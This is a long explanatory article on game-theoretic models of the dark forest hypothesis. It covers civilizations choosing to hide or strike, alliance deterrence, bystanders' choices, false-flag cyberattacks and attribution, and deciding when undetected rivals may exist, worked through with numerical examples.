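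With mutation on, the hunting ground never settles. In runs of 30,000 steps, the share of non-hostile civilizations that strike fluctuated between 17% and 79%, compared with 1% to 3% in the default setting.

### Civilizations that learn and grow

In the second simulation, the reasoning model, civilizations make decisions instead of inheriting them. They appear at random times in unoccupied places and start small. They grow by using resources they share with neighbours, and occasionally their capability jumps fivefold. Larger civilizations are easier to find, and strikes succeed more often against weaker targets.

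Each civilization estimates the danger from what it has seen. It counts the civilizations it has found but not struck, and how many of those someone else destroys. At first it puts the chance of destruction at about 0.005, as if it had watched 20 civilizations and seen almost none destroyed. One destruction would raise the estimate to about 0.05, and three in a row to 0.13. It then hides or strikes according to the formulas in *Dark Forest Theory*, adjusted for unequal strength and for targets that haven't found it. These civilizations don't model one another's thinking. They resemble level-1 agents, except that they learn how often others attack instead of assuming that others act at random.

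Ou again ran each setting 12 times for 3,000 steps and reports medians. Among civilizations that had survived for 100 steps, only 10% still broadcast. Those in hiding had seen strikes and typically estimated the danger at 0.13, while those still broadcasting had never revised their first estimate. When Ou prevented civilizations from learning, they all broadcast.

Non-hostile civilizations struck 36% of those they found, depending heavily on the difference in strength:

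| Target compared with the finder | Share that non-hostile finders struck |
|---|---|
| At least five times weaker | 68% |
| Two to five times weaker | 60% |
| About equal | 1% |
| Stronger | 0% |

Hostile civilizations were not necessary for this. Without any, the overall figure was 37%.

Newcomers suffered most, and only 13% survived for 100 steps. They arrive broadcasting because they have not yet seen any violence, and most of those that died had not yet found another civilization. When Ou fixed all civilizations at the same strength, 87% of newcomers survived and no civilization struck first, although 99% of established civilizations hid. About 160 civilizations were alive at a time instead of about 20. Violence can't explain all of that difference, because growing civilizations also take up space in which new ones could have appeared.

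### Why the simulations disagree about striking

The trait for striking others almost disappears in the selection model's default setting, while ordinary civilizations in the reasoning model strike more than a third of those they find. The results differ because of weak targets, since striking an equal is rarely worthwhile in either model. Civilizations in the reasoning model can pick out the weak, whereas those in the selection model are all equally strong and must strike either everything they find or nothing.

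A numerical example shows why weak civilizations are tempting targets. Suppose a strong civilization's strikes against a weak one succeed 99% of the time, the weak one's strikes against it succeed 5% of the time, and strikes between equals succeed 70% of the time. The strong civilization estimates a 0.13 chance that the other will strike, and striking brings it a loss of 0.0005 of the loss from extinction, as in Ou's runs. The table gives its expected losses as fractions of the loss from extinction.

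| | Weak target | Equal target |
|---|---|---|
| Strike, at a cost of 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.21 |
| Strike, at a cost of 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| Wait | 0.0065 | 0.09 |

A weak neighbour poses only a small danger. That danger still outweighs the cost of striking when the cost is low, but at the higher cost, waiting is better. The cost of striking also matters in Ou's simulation, where civilizations struck only 1% of those they found when the cost was 0.05.

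The example leaves out growth. Growth makes waiting more dangerous because a neighbour that is weak today may be strong when it strikes. Without the sudden jumps in capability, the share of finds that ended in a strike fell from 36% to 18%. It fell to 14% when civilizations couldn't learn from the strikes they saw, and also to 14% when each strike had a 60% chance of revealing the attacker to everyone.

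The most informative run gave every civilization the same fixed strength. The civilizations reasoned just as before, but none struck first, so reasoning alone doesn't produce the attacks. Ou did not add growth to the selection model, so it doesn't show whether evolution also favours striking the weak. Evolution probably would if strikes took few enough resources.

Kuusela and Roy's results also depend on how much a civilization loses by attacking. They set this loss at either zero or a tenth of the loss from being destroyed. The higher value is twice the one at which strikes nearly stopped in Ou's reasoning model. At zero, the strong civilization always attacked a weak one that might overtake it. At a tenth, level-2 civilizations attacked only when they doubted the other's intentions, while level-1 civilizations attacked because they expected random violence from any stronger neighbour. Growth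 is therefore more dangerous for a weak party when the strong one loses little by attacking or expects its neighbours to be dangerous.

These percentages don't estimate real probabilities. Ou chose the settings, including the very low penalty for striking and the newcomers' belief that almost nobody attacks, and describes the simulations as illustrations, not evidence about the universe. The simulations also leave out alliances and movement.

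### Scarcity, crowding and the reactions of others

In other simulations too, silence is common and attacks depend on conditions. Yan (2025) placed civilizations that learn and remember on a grid. Silence was evolutionarily stable, meaning that other strategies could not displace it once it was common. The dark forest appeared only when resources were extremely scarce and civilizations were crowded together, so the novel's axiom about finite matter plays a part. But Yan's civilizations choose actions with a formula based on a theory of deterrence, so their caution is partly assumed. Other simulations, such as *What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (2024), use language models to play the civilizations.

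Kwan Hong Tan published a simulation, *When does a Dark Forest emerge?*, in September 2026, four days after the preprint on credible contact. As Dam describes it, civilizations enter and leave a bounded galaxy and update their beliefs about one another. Tan concludes that a dark forest is a phase such a system can enter under certain conditions, not an inevitable outcome.

In Tan's model, an attack makes nearby observers more hostile, which can make the neighbourhood more dangerous for everyone, including the attacker. The attacker ignores this when deciding whether to strike, because it considers only the chance that its target will survive and retaliate. In Ou's model, civilizations do consider the risk that a strike will reveal them to others, and they strike less often when that risk is high.

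## Allies, bystanders and attackers who cannot be identified

In Tan's simulation, observers are programmed to become more hostile after an attack, but real third parties can choose how to respond. An ally may keep or break its promise to retaliate, and a neighbour may join the victim's defence or hope that the attacker will stop there. If several parties could have carried out the attack, the victim may not know whom to punish. In all these cases the parties know who the others are, but an attack could also have witnesses that nobody has detected.

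### What an ally adds to deterrence

Between two countries, a first strike that disarms the other side with probability d is worthwhile when the chance of being attacked is above 1 − d. If d is 0.9, that threshold is 10%.

Suppose the victim has an ally that the strike can't reach, and that the ally retaliates with probability a if the victim cannot. The striker escapes punishment only if it disarms the victim and the ally does nothing, which has probability d(1 − a). The threshold for a strike therefore rises from 1 − d to 1 − d(1 − a). If d is 0.9, an ally that would retaliate half the time raises the threshold from 10% to 55%.

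It is hard to convince an attacker that there is even a 50% chance the ally will retaliate. The ally would be acting after the attack had already happened, and retaliating could lead to an attack on its own cities. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris. France was already building its own nuclear weapons. An ally can make its promise more believable by stationing troops in the country it has promised to defend, since an attack there would then kill its own soldiers.

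### Voting on retaliation

If several governments have to agree before anyone retaliates, an attacker can also hope that they will fail to agree. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, studies a coalition whose members own their weapons jointly and vote on using them. No nuclear alliance works this way today. American nuclear weapons in Europe, for example, remain under American control.

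Suppose an attacker gains B if the coalition doesn't retaliate and loses C if it does, and let R be the chance of retaliation. Attacking is then worth (1 − R)B − RC. This is positive, and the attacker goes ahead, when:

R < B/(B + C)

If retaliation would cost the attacker four times what it hopes to gain, any R above 20% is enough to deter it.

The coalition can raise R by requiring fewer votes, but it will then retaliate more often when nobody has attacked, or against the wrong country. In one of Aambø's settings there are four members. Each votes to retaliate after 60% of real attacks and 20% of false alarms, independently of the others. Aambø's formulas then give:

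| Votes needed | Retaliates after a real attack | Retaliates after a false alarm | Deters attackers whose gain is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 97% | 59% | 38 times their loss from retaliation |
| 2 of 4 | 82% | 18% | 4.6 times |
| 3 of 4 | 48% | 3% | 0.9 times |
| 4 of 4 | 13% | 0.2% | 0.15 times |

A single member deciding alone would make more mistakes and give an attacker less to fear than the coalition does with a two-vote rule. Requiring unanimity, as NATO does for its common decisions, nearly eliminates mistakes but leaves an attacker with little to fear.

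Aambø compared seven ways of weighting the votes in 14 settings, scoring each rule by its rate of correct retaliation minus its rate of mistaken retaliation. Giving members equal votes and requiring two votes to retaliate tied for the best average score with a scheme that gives two members more weight. Aambø calls the equal-vote rule majority rule, although two votes out of four is only half. The coalition retaliated on average after 92% of attacks and 12% of false alarms, excluding one setting in which the members were almost guessing.

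For nuclear weapons, 12% seems far too high. The score gives mistaken and missed retaliation equal weight, and it ignores that false alarms may be much more common than attacks. If there were 50 false alarms for every attack, the two-vote rule in the table would produce about nine mistaken retaliations per attack. A stricter rule looks even better when members are more accurate. If each votes to retaliate after 85% of attacks and 5% of false alarms, requiring three votes instead of two cuts the chance of retaliating after a false alarm from 1.4% to 0.05%, and the coalition still responds to 89% of attacks.

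In the model, voting reduces errors because members make mistakes independently of one another, which Aambø admits is highly unlikely in practice. If all four relied on the same radar, they would be right or wrong together, and every rule in the table would give the same result as one member deciding alone. Aambø also assumes that members vote honestly, but a country within range of the attacker's missiles might vote against retaliation even if it were sure of the facts.

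### Why a neighbour stays out

A country with no allies may still hope that its neighbours will see an attack on it as a threat to themselves. In 1938 Hitler presented his claim to Czechoslovakia's Sudetenland as a limited grievance about the ethnic Germans living there. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models what a bystander should conclude from an attack like this.

The game has an attacker and two possible victims:

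1. The attacker privately knows what it would gain from conquering each victim. The victims know only that the first is worth at least as much to it as the second. Each attack costs the attacker c.
2. If the attacker moves against the first victim, that victim surrenders or fights. If it fights, the second victim sees this and decides whether to join.
3. Unless the two have fought together, the attacker can then turn on the second victim.

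In Che and colleagues' numerical example, a victim loses 1 from being conquered and 0.4 from fighting. The attacker beats a lone victim 80% of the time and a pair 20% of the time. A victim that fights alone therefore expects to lose 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, which is more than the 1 it would lose by surrendering. Two that fight together expect to lose only 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 each, so they do better by fighting.

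The neighbour's expected loss is 0.6 if it joins. If it stays out, it loses 1 when it is the next target and nothing otherwise, so it should join only if it thinks the chance of being next is above 60%. Che and colleagues call this cutoff the belief threshold, κ. In general, κ is the attacker's chance of beating the pair plus the cost of fighting as a share of the loss from conquest.

A neighbour that knew it was next would join, and the first victim, knowing this, would fight. The neighbour decides after seeing what the first victim does, so it doesn't have the usual worry about being left to fight alone. Only doubt about the attacker's aims can stop the two from fighting together. If the neighbour's estimate of the chance that it is next is below κ, it stays out, and the first victim surrenders because it would otherwise fight alone.

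### Why costlier attacks can make division easier

Suppose that the attacker's possible gains are two independent draws, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the larger one belongs to the first victim. An attacker that expects surrender will attack if the larger gain is above c, which has probability 1 − c². Both gains are above c with probability (1 − c)². After seeing the first attack, the neighbour should therefore put its own chance of being next at:

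(1 − c)²/(1 − c²) = (1 − c)/(1 + c)

The probability that a country's attacker would also attack its neighbour falls as c, the cost of attacking, rises. This cost can include diplomatic and moral penalties as well as money and lives. If c is low, almost anyone who attacks one country would attack the next one too. If c is very high, the attacker must have had an unusually strong reason to attack this particular victim, and may have no such reason to attack the neighbour.

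| Cost of an attack (c) | Neighbour's chance of being next if the first victim is expected to surrender | Neighbour | First victim attacked | Neighbour involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 82% | Joins | 50% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 67% | Joins | 0% | 0% |
| 0.24 | 61% | Joins | 0% | 0% |
| 0.26 | 59% | Can stay out | 93% | 55% |
| 0.50 | 33% | Can stay out | 75% | 25% |

In the first three rows, the attacker expects to face both victims, so attacking is worthwhile only if its two gains add up to at least ten times c. When c is 0.2 or higher, no attacker gains enough to face both. When c passes 0.25, the neighbour's estimate drops below 60% and attacks jump from zero to about 94%. Raising c makes attacks much more common because it gives the neighbour a reason to think the attack does not concern it.

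Joint resistance is still an equilibrium when c is above 0.25. If everyone expects the victims to unite, only an attacker willing to fight both would attack, so the neighbour should take any attack as a sign that it is in danger. The last two rows show the equilibrium that attackers prefer. In another equilibrium, the victims sometimes unite, though this is very unlikely when c is just above 0.25. Lowering the cost of aggression would not help either, since at a cost of 0.1 half of all possible attackers would fight both victims at once.

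An attacker can encourage division by insisting that its first victim is a special case. Che and colleagues give the example of Russia's historical claims to Crimea in 2014. The victim wants other countries to believe that they are also at risk. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has told European audiences that Russian weapons aimed at Ukraine are already pointed at its neighbours.

These cases fit the model but don't test it. Britain may have given way over the Sudetenland because it misjudged Hitler's aims, but Che and colleagues also cite the political scientists Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy, who argue that Britain was mostly buying time. It could have done that while understanding that it might be the next target.

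### Treaties that unite victims or isolate them

A non-aggression treaty with the attacker can endanger both victims, including the one that signs it for protection. In the example, at a cost of 0.2, both are safe without a treaty because the attacker expects them to unite. Suppose the neighbour signs one, with a penalty of 0.05 for either side that breaks it. This gives the attacker less reason to attack the neighbour, whose chance of being next falls from 67% to 59%. Joining the first victim's defence would break the treaty, so the chance at which the neighbour would join rises from 60% to 65%. It can now stay out, and the attacker then moves against the first victim in 96% of cases and against both in 56%.

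Che and colleagues compare this to the August 1939 pact between Germany and the Soviet Union. The pact made the invasion of Poland look like a limited war, but Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later.

A defence treaty between the two victims works the other way round. At a cost of 0.5, the neighbour expects to lose 0.33 by staying out and 0.6 by joining. A penalty of more than 0.27 for breaking its promise would make it join even though it still thinks it is probably safe, and no attack would then be worthwhile. This requires someone who can impose the penalty.

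An alliance can also make its members less willing to help outsiders. Suppose the neighbour has a reliable ally that would fight beside it if the attacker came. The neighbour's expected loss from a later attack would then be 0.6, the same as from joining the first victim now. Since the later attack might never come, the neighbour does better to wait.

Che and colleagues suggest that NATO protection may have led Russia to expect little resistance from Ukraine's neighbours in 2022, but they don't claim the alliance's enlargement caused the invasion. NATO countries sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons without sending troops to fight, an option the model doesn't include.

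### Leaving the first strike to someone else

Parties that all know they are in danger can still fail to act, because each would rather someone else took the risk. *Counterterrorism*, a game-theoretic article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, applies this to governments facing terrorists. Governments do too little to attack terrorist groups, because an attack protects every country the group might have targeted. They do too much to guard their own airports, which mainly protects themselves and may send the terrorists to other countries.

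Who decides first can affect how much the threatened parties do. *The collective security dilemma of preemptive strikes* (Konrad, 2024) studies targets that differ in value to the raiders threatening them and that can neutralize some raiders in advance. The fewest raids occur when the least attractive target decides first and the most attractive one last.

For example, suppose three raiders threaten a rich country, a middling one and a poor one. Each raider attacks the richest country that nobody has raided yet, and each country can stop one raider at a cost smaller than the damage from a raid.

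| | Poor country decides first | Rich country decides first |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | The poor country stops one raider, because the other two will prefer richer targets | The rich country does nothing, because stopping one raider would leave others to raid it |
| Second decision | The middling country stops one of the remaining two | The middling country does nothing, for the same reason |
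| Third decision | The rich country stops the last one | The poor country stops one raider and is safe |
| Raids | 0 | 2 |

A country acts only when stopping one more raider would make it safe, so the country in the greatest danger has the least reason to act first. This is a problem if the other countries are waiting for it to lead.

When the threatened parties are alike and decide at the same time, they face the volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer is enough but volunteering requires a sacrifice. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) analyses the games in Liu's novels, and Dam notes that it applies this dilemma to the decision to strike another civilization.

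Suppose, for illustration, that n civilizations have all found the same dangerous neighbour. A single strike will destroy it. Each of them loses L if nobody strikes, and a civilization that strikes pays K. If each strikes with probability x, one that holds back loses L only when none of the other n − 1 strikes. In the symmetric equilibrium, holding back and striking are equally good:

(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ × L = K

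| Civilizations that have found the target | Each strikes, K = 10% of L | Nobody strikes | Each strikes, K = 50% of L | Nobody strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 44% | 6% | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% | 7% | 46% |

If a strike has little downside for the striker, free-riding barely protects the target. As the number of hunters grows, each becomes less willing to strike, but the chance that none strikes never exceeds K/L. Free-riding protects the target much better when a strike has a large downside, for example because it would reveal the striker's position to the other hunters.

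The dilemma also has equilibria in which one particular civilization always strikes and the rest rely on it. Hunters that cannot communicate would struggle to agree on which one.

### Hiding behind a more obvious suspect

A hidden attacker may also hope that its victim will blame someone else. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, hackers brought down the organizers' computer systems. The malware resembled the work of North Korean hackers, and some of the traffic came from North Korean internet addresses. But according to American officials, the attackers worked for Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. Security researchers later found that someone had forged part of the malware to make it match North Korean code.

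*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses this attack to introduce a model of one defender and several possible attackers. The defender sees a signal that can indicate an attack when there was none, miss a real one, or point to the wrong culprit. In 1998, for example, American investigators at first traced intrusions into military networks to Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to originate. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

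In the model, a country attacks if its gain is larger than the harm from retaliation multiplied by how much attacking raises the chance of retaliation. The increase matters because innocent countries can suffer retaliation too. If Aambø's coalition needed only one vote, for example, a country that kept the peace could face a 59% chance of retaliation after a false alarm, and attacking would raise this only to 97%. The defender retaliates against a suspect only if what it gains by punishing the culprit outweighs the risk of hitting an innocent country.

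Suspicion therefore links attackers that are otherwise unrelated. Suppose a defender notices every attack but can never tell which of two countries, A and B, made it. It retaliates against each with a probability equal to its belief that that country is guilty. Each country's gain from attacking is equally likely to be anything between zero and the full harm from retaliation. At first each is the culprit half the time, so each attacks if its gain is more than half the harm from retaliation, which happens in half of its opportunities.

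Now suppose that A's gains all rise by 0.5, perhaps because it has a more aggressive leader.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's belief that A is guilty | 50% | 60% |
| Defender's belief that B is guilty | 50% | 40% |
| A attacks when it has the chance | 50% | 90% |
| B attacks when it has the chance | 50% | 60% |

B attacks more often, although its own gains haven't changed, because the defender is now more inclined to blame A. B's extra attacks take some suspicion off A. With perfect attribution, A's new leader would not have changed B's behavior.

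The process stops short of constant attacks because the defender's suspicion of each country depends on how aggressive it is compared with the other. If both countries doubled their attacks, the defender would suspect each as much as before, and neither would be better hidden. Baliga and colleagues prove that their model always has exactly one equilibrium, so aggression can spread among the suspects without the sudden collapse seen in a stag hunt.

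They conclude that a country can't deter its cyber adversaries one at a time. If the United States concentrated on Russia and China, smaller powers would attack more, which would make it easier for Russia and China to pass off their own attacks as someone else's. Their model also predicts that false flags will imitate countries that are aggressive or whose attacks are easy to detect and trace. North Korea was seen as aggressive in 2018, since the United States had already blamed it for hacking Sony Pictures. But Russia had its own reasons to attack that year's Winter Olympics, from which its national team was banned for doping, and it might have attacked even with no one to imitate. The case is good evidence that attackers choose a plausible suspect, but weaker evidence that having one makes them attack.

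### When better detection weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues show that detecting more attacks can backfire on a defender. Suppose that A and B would each gain from an attack, but by less than 80% of the harm they would suffer from retaliation, and that the defender retaliates only if it is at least 70% sure who is responsible.

The defender's first alarm system detects 80% of A's attacks and none of B's. Only A's attacks can set off the alarm, so the defender retaliates against A when it sounds. This deters A, but B still attacks whenever it can.

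The defender then buys a system that detects 80% of both countries' attacks but gives the same alarm for each. If both attack equally often, an alarm leaves the defender only 50% sure who attacked, so it doesn't retaliate. A no longer fears retaliation and starts attacking too, so the defender deters fewer attacks than before even though it detects more.

Looking for more certainty can have a similar effect. Suppose A causes 75 of every 100 alarms and B causes the other 25. The defender is 75% sure that A is responsible for any given alarm, and retaliates against A every time. It then hires investigators who can prove A's guilt in 40% of the cases in which A is guilty, or 30 of the 75. A is responsible for 45 of the 70 remaining alarms, or 64%, which is too low for the defender to retaliate. A used to face retaliation after every attack that set off an alarm, and now faces it after 40% of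 them. Unless the defender lowers its standard when proof is missing, A will attack more.

Some improvements in detecting and attributing attacks reliably strengthen deterrence. Baliga and colleagues list reducing false alarms, detecting more attacks without making the culprit harder to identify, and missing an attack where the defender would otherwise have blamed the wrong party. In their model, adding a more destructive means of retaliation always helps the defender, but adding a milder one can weaken deterrence, presumably because the defender will sometimes use it instead of a harsher one.

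A defender does better if it can commit to a policy in advance. It should then retaliate more after some signals than it would otherwise want to, and sometimes less when the culprit is especially unclear. It should also direct its extra threats at the adversaries easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, an essay for a wider audience, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) recommend combining aggressive retaliation when an attack's origin is clear with restraint when it isn't.

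### Whether to name the attacker

A victim that knows who attacked it still has to decide whether to say so. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) sets out when it is better to blame the attacker publicly and when to tolerate the attack. Co-author Robert Axelrod told R&D World that public blame is not always right because the attacker may not be vulnerable to it. Blaming a country that doesn't care can make the victim look helpless, and publishing the evidence may reveal how the victim's investigators work.

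Suppose, with invented numbers, that the victim gains 5 by blaming an attacker that is vulnerable and loses 3 by blaming one that is not. It should blame the attacker if it thinks the chance that the attacker is vulnerable is above 3/8. Half of its rivals are vulnerable, but fear of exposure makes them attack only a fifth as often as the others. The chance that an attack came from a vulnerable rival is therefore 1/6, so the victim should keep quiet.

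The victim can't always decline to name its attacker, though. If vulnerable rivals knew that the victim would never name them, they would attack as often as the others. The chance that an attacker was vulnerable would then rise back to one half, and naming attackers would be worthwhile again. In equilibrium the victim names some attackers and tolerates others, and vulnerable rivals attack three fifths as often as the rest.

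In the Olympic case, unnamed American officials told the Washington Post within weeks that Russia was responsible. The United States did not formally accuse anyone until October 2020, when prosecutors charged six GRU officers with this attack and several others. A criminal charge requires evidence that could stand up in court, so the delay doesn't prove that the American government was considering whether blame would hurt Russia.

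## Deciding when there may be rivals nobody has detected

The investigators of the Olympic attack could start from a list of countries with the skill and a motive, but a civilization that has just found another has no such list. Its telescopes may have missed a third civilization that is watching them both and will respond to whatever the first does next. Dam calls the roster open when no agent can know that its list of the others is complete.

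Doubt about whether a rival exists is different from doubt about a known rival. A government that suspects its neighbour of hiding a weapons programme knows whom to watch, but it cannot learn from the neighbour's weapons whether there is another rival. It can search for others, and each search that finds nothing makes them less likely, but no number of searches can rule them out. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that a hidden agent is close enough to interfere, and that a search would find such an agent four times in five. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to 8%. If a second, independent search also finds nothing, it falls to 1.7%.

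### Avengers and witnesses

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, applied the logic of Cold War deterrence to a civilization that is thinking of destroying another before it becomes dangerous. Korhonen assumes that civilizations weigh risks and benefits, that nothing travels faster than light, and that technology has limits, so no attack or defence is certain to work. The attacker then escapes punishment only if four things are true:

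- it has identified every target that matters
- it hits them hard enough
- it permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate
- no undetected civilization is both able and willing to attack it in response

If the attacker is 95% sure of each, the chance of punishment is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. If it is 90% sure of each, the chance is 34%.

The undetected civilization might be a colony of the victim, or a stranger more advanced than either side. An unprovoked attack would show it that the attacker was dangerous. Korhonen argues that attacking is risky whether civilizations are far apart or close together. If a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart. Signs of the victim's technology would take 200 years to reach the attacker, and a strike at close to the speed of light would take another 200, so the victim would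 have 400 years to arm itself or settle other star systems. If civilizations were close enough together for quick strikes, there would probably be many witnesses.

Survivors of an attack are also a danger, because their population could recover. Korhonen says that 5,000 people whose numbers grew by 1% a year would become seven billion in little more than 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, but that is still a short time for an attacker that wants lasting safety.

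Three of the four conditions concern the victim, and an attacker who is 95% sure of each still faces a 14% chance of punishment. The fourth is that no hidden civilization would respond. If the attacker is 95% sure of that too, the total chance of punishment is 18.5%, but if it is only 50% sure, the chance is 57%. Nobody has evidence for any of these figures, and Korhonen leaves readers to judge whether an attacker could ever be 95% sure. The attacker also has to compare the danger of attacking with the danger of waiting. A civilization that saw a 30% chance of being destroyed by its neighbour might accept an 18.5% chance of punishment.

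A neighbour that looks weak may also be bait. Korhonen suggests that an advanced civilization might imitate the signals of a young one to find out who attacks it.

Yu's *The Dark Forest Rule* (2015) revised the novel's rule to say that civilizations should hide to avoid unknown risks. Dam quotes its argument that a civilization that discovers another should neither destroy it nor study it, because more advanced civilizations may notice anything it does. Similarly, a hunter who shoots a child in the forest may attract other hunters looking for the shooter. The argument assumes that more advanced civilizations exist, can trace a strike to its source and would pursue the attacker.

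Korhonen and Yu both advise against striking, but they disagree about broadcasting. Korhonen considers it fairly safe to send messages to the stars, since hidden civilizations mainly threaten aggressors and a hostile listener would have to worry about retaliation and traps. Yu thinks any activity may attract attention, and that hidden civilizations could threaten anyone they notice.

### Why one neighbour suggests many

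Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that the possibility of hidden civilizations makes a known neighbour less dangerous than it seems. They are answering Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, who considered only two players.

Some invented numbers can illustrate their two-step reasoning. Suppose an astronomer thinks there is a 10% chance that civilizations are common. Nearly all civilizations would have a close neighbour if they were common, but only 1% would if they were rare. Finding a close neighbour then raises the chance that civilizations are common from 10% to 92%, so there are probably many more that nobody has seen.

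Second, if many nearby civilizations usually attacked one another, humanity and its neighbour would probably not both still exist. Something must therefore be preventing attacks, so neither side needs to strike first.

The first step is weaker if the neighbour is close for some other reason. A single civilization spread across many star systems would be close to almost everyone, even if there were no others. The second step depends on what has been preventing attacks, which Jebari and Asker leave open. If strikes between stars are impossible, or if witnesses punish attackers, a newly discovered civilization is fairly safe. But if civilizations have survived only because they are hard to find, a civilization loses that protection when another finds it. A civilization's own survival is also difficult to use as evidence, because it could not be asking the question if others had destroyed it.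 The neighbour's survival avoids part of this difficulty, since humanity could have existed even if the neighbour had been destroyed.

### Dam's model

All three arguments assume something about how hidden civilizations behave. Dam asks how much an agent can conclude without such assumptions. The agent, called the finder here, has located a neighbour that it could damage. It has three courses: strike the neighbour, collaborate with it or do neither. It wants to survive for as long as possible. The model works as follows:

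1. There is a first step and then n later steps. The finder chooses a course at the start and keeps to it. If it chooses to strike, it does so in every step until the neighbour is gone.
2. The finder has a probability a of surviving a step in which nobody attacks it. Nobody attacks it in the first step.
3. In each later step, the neighbour may attack, return the finder's collaboration or do nothing.
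4. Hidden agents may attack the finder, attack the neighbour or help the finder survive. They may do this regardless of the finder's course or in reply to it. One of them may be close enough for its reply to arrive in the first later step.
5. Actions in one step take effect at the start of the next, and no attack is certain to succeed.

The value of a course is the expected number of steps at whose start the finder is still there.

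Dam's main example is a neighbour that the finder knows will attack it in every later step. Each of the neighbour's attacks succeeds 99% of the time, each of the finder's strikes succeeds 90% of the time, and a is 0.9. With two later steps there are three steps in all. Whatever the finder does, it is there at the start of the first step, and there is a 90% chance that it is there at the start of the second. The chance that it is there at the start of the third is:

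- doing neither: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01
- striking: 0.9 × 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.73

Striking is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.73 = 2.63 steps, and doing neither is worth 1.91.

Even so, the finder can't know that striking is better. Hidden agents might be about to destroy the neighbour anyway, and might attack the finder only if it strikes. Dam proves that when there are at least two later steps, the finder can know that one course is at least as good as another only if it has observed that the second course would lead to the finder's destruction.

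### How likely interference has to be

We are rarely certain which option is best when we decide, so it is more useful to ask how likely interference must be before it matters. Let m be the advantage of the better option if no hidden agent acts. In the example, m is 2.63 − 1.91 = 0.72.

Hidden agents can reverse this advantage, but they can put the other course ahead by at most a(n − 1), which is 0.9 in the example. Every course is worth at least 1 + a, because no attack can remove the finder before the second step starts, and no course is worth more than 1 + a + a(n − 1), its value if the finder is certain to survive every later step.

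If w is the probability that a hidden agent acts, the expected advantage of the better course is at least:

(1 − w)m − w × a(n − 1)

This stays positive as long as w is below:

m / (m + a(n − 1))

In the example, the threshold is 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9) = 0.445. At w = 0.4, striking is better by at least 0.07 steps whatever the finder believes about hidden agents, but at w = 0.5 it could be worse by almost 0.09 steps.

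The threshold is below one half for every course. The limit of a(n − 1) on the gap between two courses also applies when no hidden agent acts, so m is always smaller than a(n − 1).

| Later steps | Advantage of striking if no hidden agent acts (m) | Most that hidden agents can put the other course ahead | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.445 |
| 6 | 2.98 | 4.5 | 0.398 |
| 200 | 7.29 | 179.1 | 0.039 |

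An agent whose search had left an 8% chance of interference could strike the aggressor if it was planning six steps ahead, but would need the second search if it was planning 200 steps ahead.

The threshold falls so far because the finder has a 10% chance of dying in each step even if nobody attacks it. Without help, it can expect only a few more steps, however long the horizon. A powerful enough helper could keep it alive for all 200 steps. If help raised its chance of surviving each step only from 90% to 95%, the threshold at 200 steps would be about 0.30.

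### What happens above the threshold

When interference is more likely than the threshold, some belief about the hidden agents favours another course. Other beliefs may still favour striking, as the example with two later steps shows:

| What hidden agents do if they act | Striking is better if the chance that they act is below |
|---|---|
| Attack the finder whatever it does | 100% |
| Attack the finder only if it strikes | 99% |
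| Attack the finder only if it strikes, and destroy the neighbour in any case | 47% |
| The same, but also help the finder if it does neither | 44.5% |

These figures assume that the hidden agents almost always succeed. In the second row, they are the avengers that Korhonen warns about. They hardly affect the decision because the neighbour will almost certainly kill a finder that does nothing. The threshold falls below one half only if hidden agents also remove the neighbour, so that doing nothing becomes safe.

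The theorem therefore shows that someone who recommends striking must either argue that interference is unlikely or make a claim about what hidden agents would do. Even if interference is very likely, the theorem doesn't show that striking is wrong under every reasonable belief. Dam notes that the arithmetic matches a known approach to decisions under uncertainty, in which a person gives some weight to a belief they trust and lets the rest go to any belief at all.

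The same applies to recommending restraint or collaboration. Korhonen and Yu assume that witnesses punish attackers, but a hidden agent might instead attack agents that seem passive, or help those that strike. Dam recommends no course. The results apply to every agent except one that knows all but one of its courses would destroy it.

### What distance and the absence of helpers change

Hidden agents that are far away can't reply quickly. If the finder supposes that no reply can arrive before later step D, replies can affect only what happens after that step. For the known aggressor, a(n − D) then replaces a(n − 1) in the formula. With six later steps, the thresholds are:

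| Earliest later step in which a reply can arrive | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.398 | 0.453 | 0.525 | 0.623 | 0.768 |

The finder can't rule out having missed someone closer, but it may think this unlikely. Suppose it sees a 5% chance of interference by agents whose replies could arrive at once, and a 50% chance of interference by agents whose replies couldn't arrive before the fifth later step. Striking is then ahead by at least 0.45 × 2.98 − 0.05 × 4.5 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.67 steps, even though interference is more likely than not.

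Ruling out helpers makes less difference to the case for striking. The threshold rises to 0.471 with two later steps and 0.474 with 200, so it no longer falls as the horizon grows, but it stays below one half. The only benefit of striking is that it removes a danger, which a hidden agent could also do by destroying the neighbour.

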